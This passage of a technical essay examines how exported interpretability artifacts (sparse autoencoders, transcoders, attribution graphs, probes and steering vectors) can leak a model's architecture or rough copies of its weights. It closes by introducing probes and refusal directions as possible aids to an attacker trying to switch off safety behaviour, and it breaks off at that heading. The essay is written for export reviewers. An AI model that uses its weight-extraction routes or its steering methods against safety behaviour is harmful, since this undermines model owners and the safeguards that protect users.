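In a dictionary trained on the residual stream, each decoder column has length d, so the dictionary reveals the model's hidden dimension. Dictionaries trained at other sites can reveal other architectural numbers. Lieberum and colleagues trained their attention SAEs on the joined outputs of all the heads in a layer, before the matrix that returns them to length d. For Gemma 2 9B these vectors have 4,096 entries, from 16 heads of 256 numbers each, so the file reveals the heads' total width. A suite covering every layer also reveals the number of layers.

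Most SAEs reveal where the activations are centred and how large they are. Lieberum and colleagues divided all the activations at a site by one fixed number during training, then rescaled the finished SAE to work on raw activations. In a JumpReLU SAE, this rescaling multiplies the biases and thresholds by that number, which leaves the original scale visible in the released file. OpenAI instead subtracted the mean of each GPT-4 activation vector's entries, then scaled the vector to length one before passing it to the SAE. A dictionary made this way contains no information about the original vectors' lengths unless the researcher adds it to the file afterwards.

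The columns also show which part of activation space the model uses. If activations never vary in some direction, a feature that points partly that way adds error to the reconstruction, and training tends to remove that component. The encoder and decoder together approximate the directions of greatest variation. A list of principal components would give similar information in far less space.

The file contains the feature directions, including the angles between them. If the features are labeled, a reader can see whether the model represents two concepts in similar or nearly perpendicular directions. An outsider with only a chat interface cannot do much more with the directions because they have no activations to compare them with.

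### Where a direction might match a real weight

An SAE does not learn a layer's computation, but some of its directions could still lie close to rows or columns of the model's weight matrices. This argument is based on how transformers compute, not on measurements.

The clearest case is the residual stream before the first layer, where each vector is usually just a row of the embedding matrix. There are then as many distinct vectors as tokens in the vocabulary, and an SAE with at least that many features could give each token its own feature. Each column would point from b_dec towards that token's row, and the dictionary would be a slightly rearranged copy of the embedding matrix. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 entries, so 262,144 features would be enough. Researchers have little scientific reason to train such an SAE, because they can read the current token from the text. Lieberum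 and colleagues' first residual-stream SAE comes after the first layer, where attention and an MLP have added their outputs.

An MLP's output is a sum of the columns of W_out, each multiplied by one neuron's value. An SAE is trained to represent activations as sums of a few directions. If only a few neurons were active for each token, the columns of W_out would be an excellent dictionary, and a well-trained SAE might learn them.

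An experiment on artificial data gives some idea of how often that could happen, although its purpose was different. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created 3,200 random vectors of length 100 and added together about 20 of them at a time to make fake activations. They then trained four types of SAE on the sums, giving each one the right number of features and the right average number of active ones. When all the original vectors were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three types recovered almost none. One of them, BatchTopK, found only three with a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

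In a more realistic version of the test, some vectors appeared far more often than others. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the vectors, and the other three SAEs recovered between 7 and 9 per cent each. Nearly all the recovered vectors were among the most common. Yet all four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. (Explained variance is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average.) So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the vectors that produced them, although the TopK result shows that it can find a substantial share.

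Columns of W_out would be harder to find in real MLPs than in these artificial sums. In the gated MLPs of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, nearly every neuron has a non-zero value for every token, and the values can be negative, so an SAE that uses a few features with positive values would match the columns poorly. Gemma 2 also rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and Lieberum and colleagues recorded the output after that step. Older models whose neurons are mostly off would be better places to look for leaked columns.

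Even a successful match would be rough. If two unit vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the component of one perpendicular to the other has length 0.6. Someone who copied weights at that accuracy would end up much further from the originals than Carlini and colleagues did using logits, and would need another method to improve the copy.

Near the end of the model, the rows of W_U are the obvious weights to compare with an SAE's features. The logit for a token is the dot product of its row with the final activation, so a feature that makes the token more likely must point at least partly along that row. But many directions raise the same logit, so the feature need not match the row closely. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied how W_U affects SAEs trained on logits. If W_U stretches one direction a hundred times more than another, an error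 in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the loss as an equal error in the second, so the SAE concentrates on the first. In one set of artificial tests with this amount of stretching, removing it before training raised the average match with the true features from 0.506 to 0.913. In tests where the features arose after the stretching, removing it made the match worse.

These results show that a dictionary trained on logits can carry traces of W_U's shape, though Xiao and Wilson did not try to recover any weights from it. Their preparation step matters more for export. To remove the stretching, the researcher computes the singular value decomposition of W_U and uses it to transform the activations. Training then uses the weights directly, so the bound on what activations reveal no longer applies to the file. A researcher who includes the transformation with the SAE so that others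 can apply it to new activations may be publishing much of W_U in another form. Reviewers therefore have reason to check the preprocessing code and any extra matrices in an SAE file before approving it.

### What random baselines and random seeds show

Researchers often take good benchmark scores as evidence that an SAE has found the model's real features, which would mean that a high-scoring dictionary has to contain a lot of information specific to the model. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on real activations using SAEs with partly random components. In one, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the rest of the SAE trained. In another, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its starting value had to stay at or above 0.8. In a third, the encoder's matrix stayed random.

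On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a fully trained JumpReLU SAE explained 85 per cent of the variance, compared with 79 per cent for an SAE with restricted directions and 58 per cent for one with fixed random directions. The gap between the restricted and fully trained SAEs was smaller on the other benchmarks. When another model used short descriptions of BatchTopK SAE features to predict when they would activate, it was 88 per cent accurate for the restricted SAE and 90 per cent for the fully trained one. The restricted SAEs also did about as well as the fully trained ones in a test of editing facts, such as which country a city is in.

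The SAE with fixed random directions is the most useful of these for someone worried about exposing weights. Its decoder columns contain no information about Gemma 2 because training never changed them, but it still explained more than half the variance and did well on some benchmarks. A dictionary can therefore be useful even if its directions contain no information about the model. Whatever this SAE learned about Gemma 2 is in its encoder, thresholds and biases.

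The restricted SAEs are weaker evidence than their scores suggest. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, up to 36 per cent of each direction's squared length can come from training. The SAE had 73,728 such directions, which could therefore hold a lot of model-specific information. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict against SAEs.

Training the same SAE twice from different random starting values is another way to see how much of its dictionary comes from the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the same data in the same order. They matched the features of the two SAEs and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30 per cent of features were shared between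 SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and 42 per cent between smaller SAEs on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

Agreement depends heavily on the type of SAE. Those results are for TopK SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with ReLU ones. Earlier researchers had reported more than 90 per cent agreement for smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. Agreement fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. Comparisons between Gemma Scope dictionaries can overstate consistency, because Google DeepMind started all of them from the same random seed.

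A larger study found that features that vary with the seed are more orderly than they may look. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. When they compared only decoder directions, 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, while about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Removing stable features affected the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

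The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but as a group they occupied nearly the same lower-dimensional region of activation space each time. The SAEs seem to have found the same region and divided it up differently. A dictionary therefore reveals the region reliably, even where its individual directions depend partly on the random seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Far fewer features were stable, even though their automatically written explanations could still score well. This is good evidence that the stable directions in an ordinary dictionary come from what the model learned, and not just from the text or the architecture. It does not mean that those directions are close to any particular weights.

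The seed studies provide some evidence on whether features copy rows of the embedding matrix or W_U. Those rows are the same in every run, so an SAE that copied them accurately would find the same directions whatever its seed. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that early layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 were generally less stable than later ones. Agreement was therefore lower in the layers where close copies seem most likely. Some of the stable features in those layers could still be copies, but checking this would require comparing them with the real weights.

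### Dictionaries that several models share

A dictionary does not determine a model's weights, because the same dictionary can often fit two models with different weights almost equally well, at least when one model descends from the other. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to its chat version, which has had further training. The reconstructions harmed the chat model's predictions only slightly more than reconstructions from SAEs trained on the chat model itself.

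Ognev and colleagues extended this to unrelated models by training a single SAE on base models of about a billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. These models have different vocabularies and hidden dimensions, so their activations cannot share one set of directions. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but the models share the same feature numbering. For example, feature 500 should respond to the same concept in all four models, but each model's decoder has its own direction for it.

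About half the time during training, the models jointly determined which features to activate, and the rest of the time a single model chosen at random determined them. The shared SAE kept 96.6 per cent of the explained variance of SAEs trained separately for each model. A new model could be added later by training only its own encoder, decoder and biases. Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B, added this way, did about as well as with an SAE of its own. Labels written for the shared features often carried over between models too.

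Ognev and colleagues scored how each feature related to a model's inputs (its meaning) and outputs (its function), then compared the scores across models. The average correlation was 0.52 for meaning and 0.48 for function. Models seem to detect many of the same concepts but use them partly differently, and the weights determine how a model uses a concept. The evidence so far covers small models trained mostly on similar kinds of text, and a frontier model may well have concepts that no small open model shares.

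*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses the same encoder and decoder for every model. Each model has a pair of adapters that translate its activations into a common space and back. For matching text, the sets of 32 active features in two models had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.6, which means that about 24 of the 32 were the same. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. The adapters hold the model-specific information, so the dictionary reveals little about any single model. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits the dictionary into one decoder for concepts that the models share and a private decoder for each model's remaining concepts. A developer using this design could release the shared part and withhold its private decoder.

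Shared dictionaries also create a risk that ordinary ones do not. Getting activations for new text normally requires running the model. But if a closed model's decoder uses the same feature numbers as an open model's encoder, an outsider could run the open model on any text, find the active features, and pass them to the closed model's decoder. This would estimate the closed model's activations without any access to the closed model.

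Ognev and colleagues measured something close to this among their four open models. Features from one model, decoded into another, explained on average about 75 per cent of the variance in the second model's activations. An outsider would do somewhat worse, because the researchers used the second model to help choose the active features and scaled the result by the size of its real activations. They report that using a fixed scale for each model instead lowers the figure by a few percentage points.

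Training such a decoder requires the closed model's activations on the same texts, so only someone inside the restricted environment could do it. They might have an innocent reason, such as reusing an open model's existing labels instead of paying for new ones. In that case, they can export the feature numbers and labels without the decoder.

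## Transcoders and replacement models: artifacts that imitate a layer's computation

An SAE's dictionary reveals little about what a layer computes, because the SAE is trained only to reconstruct its own input. A transcoder looks much the same on disk, with an encoder, a decoder and a list of features, but it is trained to predict a layer's output from the layer's input. An exported transcoder is therefore an approximation of that layer, usually an MLP. Running it requires other parts of the model, but some of its parameters are rough copies of the model's real weights.

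### How a transcoder works

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders in 2024 as a way round a difficulty in tracing a model's computations. An SAE feature is typically a combination of a great many neurons, which are the entries of the MLP's longer internal vector, and each neuron has its own nonlinear step. Following one feature through an MLP can therefore mean following thousands of neurons. A transcoder is a wider substitute for the MLP in which only a few units are active at a time. If h is the vector that enters the MLP and y is the vector that leaves it, the transcoder computes

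z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

where σ sets most of the entries of z to zero, as in an SAE. Training minimises

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + sparsity penalty

An SAE's loss has the same form, with the input in place of y. If the layer were a single matrix, a linear map fitted to its inputs and outputs would be that matrix. An MLP is nonlinear, so no single matrix can imitate it. The transcoder instead uses a different set of features, and so a different linear map, for different inputs.

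A file of activations contains a fixed set of inputs and outputs, whereas a transcoder lets the recipient estimate the MLP's output for any vector h. The estimates should be reliable only for vectors similar to those in the training data, but for those they can be very good. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), replacing an MLP in GPT-2 with a transcoder of 24,576 features raised the model's prediction error by 0.0035, equivalent to a rise of about 0.35 per cent in perplexity. Predicting an output is harder than reconstructing one, and Lieberum and colleagues found that their transcoders for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 harmed the model's predictions more than SAEs trained on the MLPs' outputs did.

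### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Let x_ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ and y_ℓ the output of that layer's MLP. The feature activations a_ℓ and the estimated output ŷ_ℓ are

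a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a_k

The loss covers all the layers together:

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c ‖W_dec,i^ℓ‖ a_i^ℓ)

Here W_dec,i^ℓ is all the decoder vectors of feature i at layer ℓ, concatenated. Because tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, the second term is roughly a count of the active features. The constants λ and c set how strict this penalty is.

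The cross-layer design shortens explanations. For a prompt asking which country goes with Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder represented the whole chain with features in layer 1.

The drawback is that a CLT file is very large. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a hidden dimension of 2,304. If a CLT has 16,384 features per layer, each feature in the first layer needs 26 decoder vectors, each in the second needs 25, and so on. That makes 351 decoder matrices, each 16,384 by 2,304.

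| | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CLT encoders | 26 × 16,384 × 2,304 | 1.0 billion |
| CLT decoders | 351 × 16,384 × 2,304 | 13.2 billion |
| The MLPs that the CLT imitates | 26 × 3 × 9,216 × 2,304 | 1.7 billion |
| All of Gemma 2 2B | | 2.6 billion |

The CLT is more than five times as large as the model and more than eight times as large as the MLPs it imitates. Per-layer transcoders can also be larger than their models. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes a set for the Qwen3 family with 163,840 features per layer at every model size, which comes to about 30 billion parameters for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

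### Features that copy neurons

A transcoder could imitate an MLP well without having any parameters in common with it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tests for this by comparing the features of 13 transcoders for open-weight models with the neurons of the layers they imitate.

In a gated MLP, each neuron corresponds to one row of the gate projection, one row of the up projection and one column of the down projection. Nearly every neuron has a non-zero value for every token, but only a few of these values are far from zero. When a neuron's value is large and positive, the neuron responds mainly to the sum of its up and gate rows, and when the value is large and negative, it responds mainly to the difference between them. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore counted each neuron as two units. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its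 encoder and decoder both matched the same neuron's directions with a cosine similarity above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional residual stream would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

The table gives their results for transcoders with about 262,000 features, measured two-thirds of the way through each model with the lower threshold.

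| Model | Neurons in the layer | Neuron features | Share of the dictionary | Share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 15,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 23,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 41,000 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 97,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features make up a larger share of the dictionary in larger models, because those models have more neurons for the same number of features to match. They are much less common in early layers. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 78 per cent of neurons had at least one matching feature in a transcoder with 32,000 features, rising to 93 per cent with 256,000 features. A wide transcoder for a late layer can therefore contain a rough copy of nearly every neuron in the layer.

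When a copy has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the original, its error is about as large as its correct part, though some copies are much closer. Someone who receives a closed model's transcoder also can't compare it with the model's weights, so they have no direct way to tell which features are copies.

If a team exported two transcoders that differed only in their random seed, a recipient could match their features and get a good idea of which directions came from real neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained such pairs. Of the features that appeared in both runs, 78 per cent were neuron features when each transcoder had 32,000 features, and 62 per cent were when each had 256,000. Averaging the matched directions might also cancel some of the error. A transcoder often has separate features for a neuron's positive and negative values. In those cases, adding and subtracting the two features'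 encoders would give separate estimates of the neuron's up and gate rows, apart from scale.

The remaining features seem to reveal much less. In transcoders that keep a fixed number of active features, many non-neuron features stayed close to their random starting values, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, which describe how each output changes with each input. Their cosine similarity was about 0.3 for both the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone, but about 0.05 for the other features. The transcoder predicts the MLP's outputs much better than it predicts how they respond to small changes in the input. The gradient methods that Milli and colleagues used to reconstruct small networks would therefore not help here, since they would recover the transcoder's parameters, which the recipient already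 has.

CLTs contain neuron features too. At the same depth in a CLT for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 features per layer, 29 per cent of features matched neurons. But the more a feature relied on its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Most of a CLT's parameters are in those decoders, so it copies much less than its size suggests. Shabalin and Piotrowski call their CLT results preliminary. They found a similar pattern in SAEs trained on MLP outputs, though these learned fewer neuron features.

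The same paper describes a training technique that export reviewers should watch for. The researcher starts each row of the encoder from the sum or difference of a real neuron's up and gate rows, plus 10 per cent noise, instead of from random numbers. This has legitimate uses, because it speeds up training and leaves fewer features that never activate. After training on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 92 per cent of the encoder's features still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11 per cent for a random start. With 262,144 features and 20,480 starting directions, about a dozen features begin from each direction, and a recipient who could group them might average away much of the noise. The finished file looks like any other transcoder, so a reviewer can tell only from the training code that it began as a noisy copy of the weights.

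### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small 18-layer model (18L) and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They then built a replacement model for 18L by replacing every MLP output with the CLT's estimate. The replacement model keeps the original embedding matrix, attention layers, normalisation steps and unembedding matrix W_U. Each CLT layer receives a residual stream that already contains errors from earlier layers, so small errors can grow.

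The largest CLT for 18L has 10 million features. Its replacement model had the same most likely next token as 18L on 50 per cent of test prompts. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, because Ameisen and colleagues left out obvious tokens by including only those that 18L predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, a model that differs this often would soon produce different text, because every token it picks affects the ones that follow.

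That figure is for the small model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest CLT had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for 18L, even though the Haiku CLT used 235 active features per token instead of 88. A replacement for Haiku might therefore do worse, though reconstruction error alone is not enough to tell. Researchers have also replaced all the relevant MLPs in image generators. In *DifFRACT* (2026), the transcoders for one such model, FLUX.1 [dev], had normalised errors of 4 to 23 per cent for the vectors that represent the image and at most 3 per cent for those that represent the text prompt.

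Reconstruction error is a fairly poor guide to how well a replacement reproduces a model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski built an alternative to transcoders from the MLPs' own neurons, keeping only the most active ones for each token and passing the result through a trained d × d matrix. It reconstructed the MLP outputs worse than transcoders did but matched the original model's predictions more closely. Exporting this kind of replacement from a restricted environment also exports the MLP weights, because it is built from them.

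### What someone with only the CLT could run

A CLT file contains none of the parts that the replacement model keeps from the original. For Gemma 2 2B, these parts total about 1 billion parameters. Without them, the recipient cannot generate tokens or find out which features a new sentence would activate. For the same reason, *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for this kind of analysis, takes both a model and its transcoders as input.

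A recipient who also has stored residual-stream activations can run the CLT on them to see which features are active in the corresponding texts. If the closed model is a further-trained version of an open-weight model, the open model can supply the parts the CLT lacks. Its embeddings and attention would probably be close to the closed model's, so the recipient could insert the CLT into the open model and run the combination. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works, but Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs transfer well between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2, which suggests that it might work reasonably well. Training the missing parts from scratch is a form of distillation, which requires outputs from the closed model as well as the CLT.

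Some researchers also want to replace attention with sparse, interpretable parts. Neuronpedia, a public library of interpretability artifacts, features *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a release by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. If researchers replace both MLPs and attention, the only original weights left are the embedding matrix, W_U and the small vectors used in normalisation. A file containing these weights and the replacements would be a functional copy of the language model, whatever its internal structure.

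It is hard to find published figures for how faithfully these complete replacements reproduce a model's predictions. Replacing attention adds a new source of error at every layer, so a complete replacement would probably match the original model less often than one that uses the same transcoders but keeps the original attention. The 50 per cent figure is therefore optimistic for a complete replacement, at least until someone trains the transcoders and the attention replacements to work together. A file containing a complete replacement would be more sensitive than a CLT alone because people could run it and train it further to correct its errors.

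### Virtual weights

A CLT contains one kind of information that the recipient can read without running anything. If a source feature s writes to the residual stream and a target feature t reads from it at a later layer, the direct effect of s on t depends on the dot product

V_st = ⟨Σ_ℓ W_dec^{s→ℓ}, W_enc^t⟩

where the sum covers the layers from the source's up to the one before the target's. Ameisen and colleagues call V_st a virtual weight, and it is the same for every prompt. The CLT for Gemma 2 2B has about 426,000 features and about 87 billion pairs of features in different layers, and the file determines the virtual weight for every pair.

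Most of these numbers mean little. So many features share the residual stream that two features can have a large virtual weight even if they never activate together. To find the connections that matter, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features activate together:

V_st × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where E is an average over many texts. The averages come from running the model, so someone with only the CLT doesn't have them. A modest table of these statistics can therefore make an exported CLT considerably more informative.

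Restricting the analysis to one subject also helps. Ameisen and colleagues took 2,931 features of 18L prominent in two-digit addition and found that most of their virtual weights made sense. Features for the numbers being added connect to features that work like entries in an addition table, which connect to features for the sum. Someone with a labelled CLT could read parts of this procedure directly from the file.

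The CLT's procedure may differ in part from the model's. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a small logical model whose workings they knew and found that a CLT could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same result. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this. In the Copenhagen example, if the real model passes the information along layer by layer, the CLT has left those steps out. This makes no difference to a thief who only wants the same outputs, but someone trying to infer the original weights can't assume that a virtual weight corresponds to any single connection in the model.

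### What an attribution graph discloses

Researchers rarely publish all of a CLT's virtual weights. They more often publish an attribution graph, which describes how a model arrived at one token on one prompt. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, 18L completes the acronym of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. The graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activating features for the letters D, A and G, which then activate a feature for the answer, "DAG".

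To make such a graph, they first adjust the replacement model to reproduce the original exactly on that prompt. They call the result a local replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses the same term and contrasts it with the full replacement, which leaves the CLT's errors in place. The local version adds an error term for the part of each MLP output that the CLT misses. It also freezes the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The matrices that carry information from one token to another stay in the calculation, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains. The graph can therefore show what information attention moved, but not why the model attended to one token instead of another.

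The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is then

A_st = a_s w_st

where a_s is the activation of the source and w_st combines the virtual weight with any paths through attention. If the graph also gives the activations, a reader can divide by a_s to find w_st. Separating out the virtual weight is harder, since tokens usually attend partly to themselves and normalisation rescales the result.

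Even exact values would reveal little about the vectors behind them. For a model with d = 4,096, a pruned graph with 300 features and 30,000 connections gives 30,000 equations in about 2.5 million unknowns, since each feature has at least one encoder vector and one decoder vector. The vectors also have the same kind of ambiguity that Carlini and colleagues met with logits, because multiplying every decoder by an invertible matrix, and every encoder by the inverse of its transpose, leaves all the dot products unchanged. A complete table of virtual weights between two layers would have a rank of at most d, so it could reveal the hidden dimension if it covered more than d features in each layer, but graphs for individual prompts contain far too few features.

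The working files behind a graph can reveal more than the graph itself. The CLT's estimate plus the error term exactly equals the real MLP output, so anyone who has the features, decoders and full error vectors can compute every MLP's output on the recorded tokens. The files may also include the frozen attention patterns. One prompt has too few tokens to determine a layer's weights, but thousands of prompts could have enough. A published graph normally has to include only the size of each error term's influence, so reviewers can ask researchers to remove the vectors.

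Error terms also measure how much of the computation a graph fails to explain. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that passes only through features, while the completeness score gives partial credit for paths that include errors. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the CLT scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, against 0.37 and 0.78 for per-layer transcoders. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a newer CLT whose layers share a fixed budget of 360 active features per token. Averaged over 100 prompts, it scored 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness than a version with the same total budget but a separate allocation for each layer.

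High scores don't guarantee that the model works the way the graph shows. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised error of about 0.4, and the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore decent evidence about short stretches of a computation but weaker evidence about long ones.

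### Whether neurons are already interpretable

Researchers turned to SAEs and transcoders because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Some now doubt that these tools are necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that MLP neurons give explanations as sparse as those from SAEs, and traces computations through the neurons directly.

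Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went further in an essay of 15 October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to the extracts in Mowshowitz's review, a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B found that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole appears to be one side of a neuron's range, positive or negative. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. He argues that many apparently mixed neurons have a single meaning that earlier researchers missed. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and he thinks it detects V shapes. Other neurons start with one meaning during training and gain related ones. One neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself".

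The comparison with earlier work is less dramatic than it first appears. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and that he now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. He also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, is hopeful but says that Cammarata may well be wrong, or may be right about neurons but wrong about what follows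 from that. The technical paper with the detailed evidence had not appeared when these replies came out.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's measurements support a weaker version of the claim. They had another model judge how easily it could tell units apart, given examples of text that activated them. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples covered the whole range of activations. Neurons also missed some specific concepts. In Gemma 3 4B, they tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right pair 75.6 per cent of the time, and the best neuron almost never did. In Gemma 4 26B, which has many small experts and therefore many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1 per cent. If that trend continues, neurons could be more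 useful in the largest models than in the small ones that most studies use.

Researchers may want to export neurons that aren't perfectly clean, because they are still convenient units for explaining a computation. A transcoder only approximates a layer's computation, but a neuron's input and output directions are rows and columns of the model's weight matrices. In Llama 3.1 8B, exporting one neuron's directions means exporting 12,288 weights, or about 25 kilobytes. An explanation that uses 100 neurons would contain about 1.2 million weights, roughly 0.015 per cent of the model. A complete atlas of the model's neurons, with their directions, would contain all of its MLP weights, which are about 70 per cent of its parameters. An atlas with only the neurons' numbers, labels and a few of their connections would contain none of those rows or columns, but readers would have to trust whoever compiled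 it.

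## Probes, steering vectors and refusal directions as aids to an attacker

Unlike a transcoder, a probe or a steering vector is usually a single list of d numbers, too small to contain much of the model. But some of these vectors control or detect safety behaviour, and might help an attacker switch it off.

### Reading a property and changing it

A linear probe gives an activation h a score

s = w·h + b

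where the vector w and the number b come from training on labelled examples. If s is above zero, the probe classifies the property as present.

A steering vector changes the activation instead. The most common kind is the difference between the average activation on texts that have a property, μ₁, and the average on texts that lack it, μ₀:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

h ← h + α v/‖v‖

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes the opposite way.

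Researchers often reuse a probe's w for steering, although the best vector for one job is rarely the best for the other. Activations vary a lot in some directions for reasons that have nothing to do with the property. A good probe gives those directions little weight, even if the two averages differ along them. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole range of vectors between the two extremes:

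w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. A very large λ gives the difference of means, and a smaller λ corrects more for the variation within classes. The tests covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the difference of means had 0.60 to 0.89. However, the difference of means was better for steering truthfulness. With both vectors set to disturb unrelated text equally, the best truthfulness probe changed the models' answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference of means did. The best sentiment probes steered about as well as the difference of means.

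A recipient can turn a probe of this kind back into a steering vector by multiplying it by Σ + λI, but this requires Σ, the covariance of the probe's training activations. A team that exports Σ with the probe therefore also exports the steering vector.

### What eight kilobytes disclose

An eight-kilobyte vector holds 4,096 numbers, about one for every two million weights in an 8-billion-parameter model, which is far too few to reconstruct the model.

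Like a file of activations, the vector reveals the model's hidden dimension. The file normally also states the layer, which is needed to use the vector. The layer number shows where the property is easy to read and sets a minimum for the model's depth. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) found that the best layer for predicting unsafe behaviour ranged from the middle of Ministral 3 14B to almost the end of Llama 3.1 70B. Yet a guess at the layer is often good enough. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer slightly before the middle of each model in advance, and its average AUROC was within 0.004 of the best layer's.

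If the researcher hasn't scaled v to length one, its length also indicates roughly how large the activations are. Activation size differs enormously between model families. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the average variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama and several thousand in Gemma. Together with d, the scale might suggest which open-weight model a company built its product on.

An accurate probe also shows that the property is linearly readable, meaning a weighted sum of the activation's entries is enough to detect it. A paper announcing the probe would disclose this anyway.

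Some researchers compute a steering vector from one pair of prompts. The vector is then the difference between two individual activations, so it could reveal something about the prompts. A vector averaged over hundreds of texts reveals much less about any one of them.

Large collections of concept vectors need a little more care, because differences between average activations obey the same linear equations as individual activations. With a library of 4,096 independent concept vectors, each recorded at both the input and the output of the same matrix, an attacker could solve for that matrix. Such a library would be unusual, since researchers normally take steering vectors from the residual stream, where attention and nonlinear steps separate one layer's vectors from the next.

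### Refusal directions

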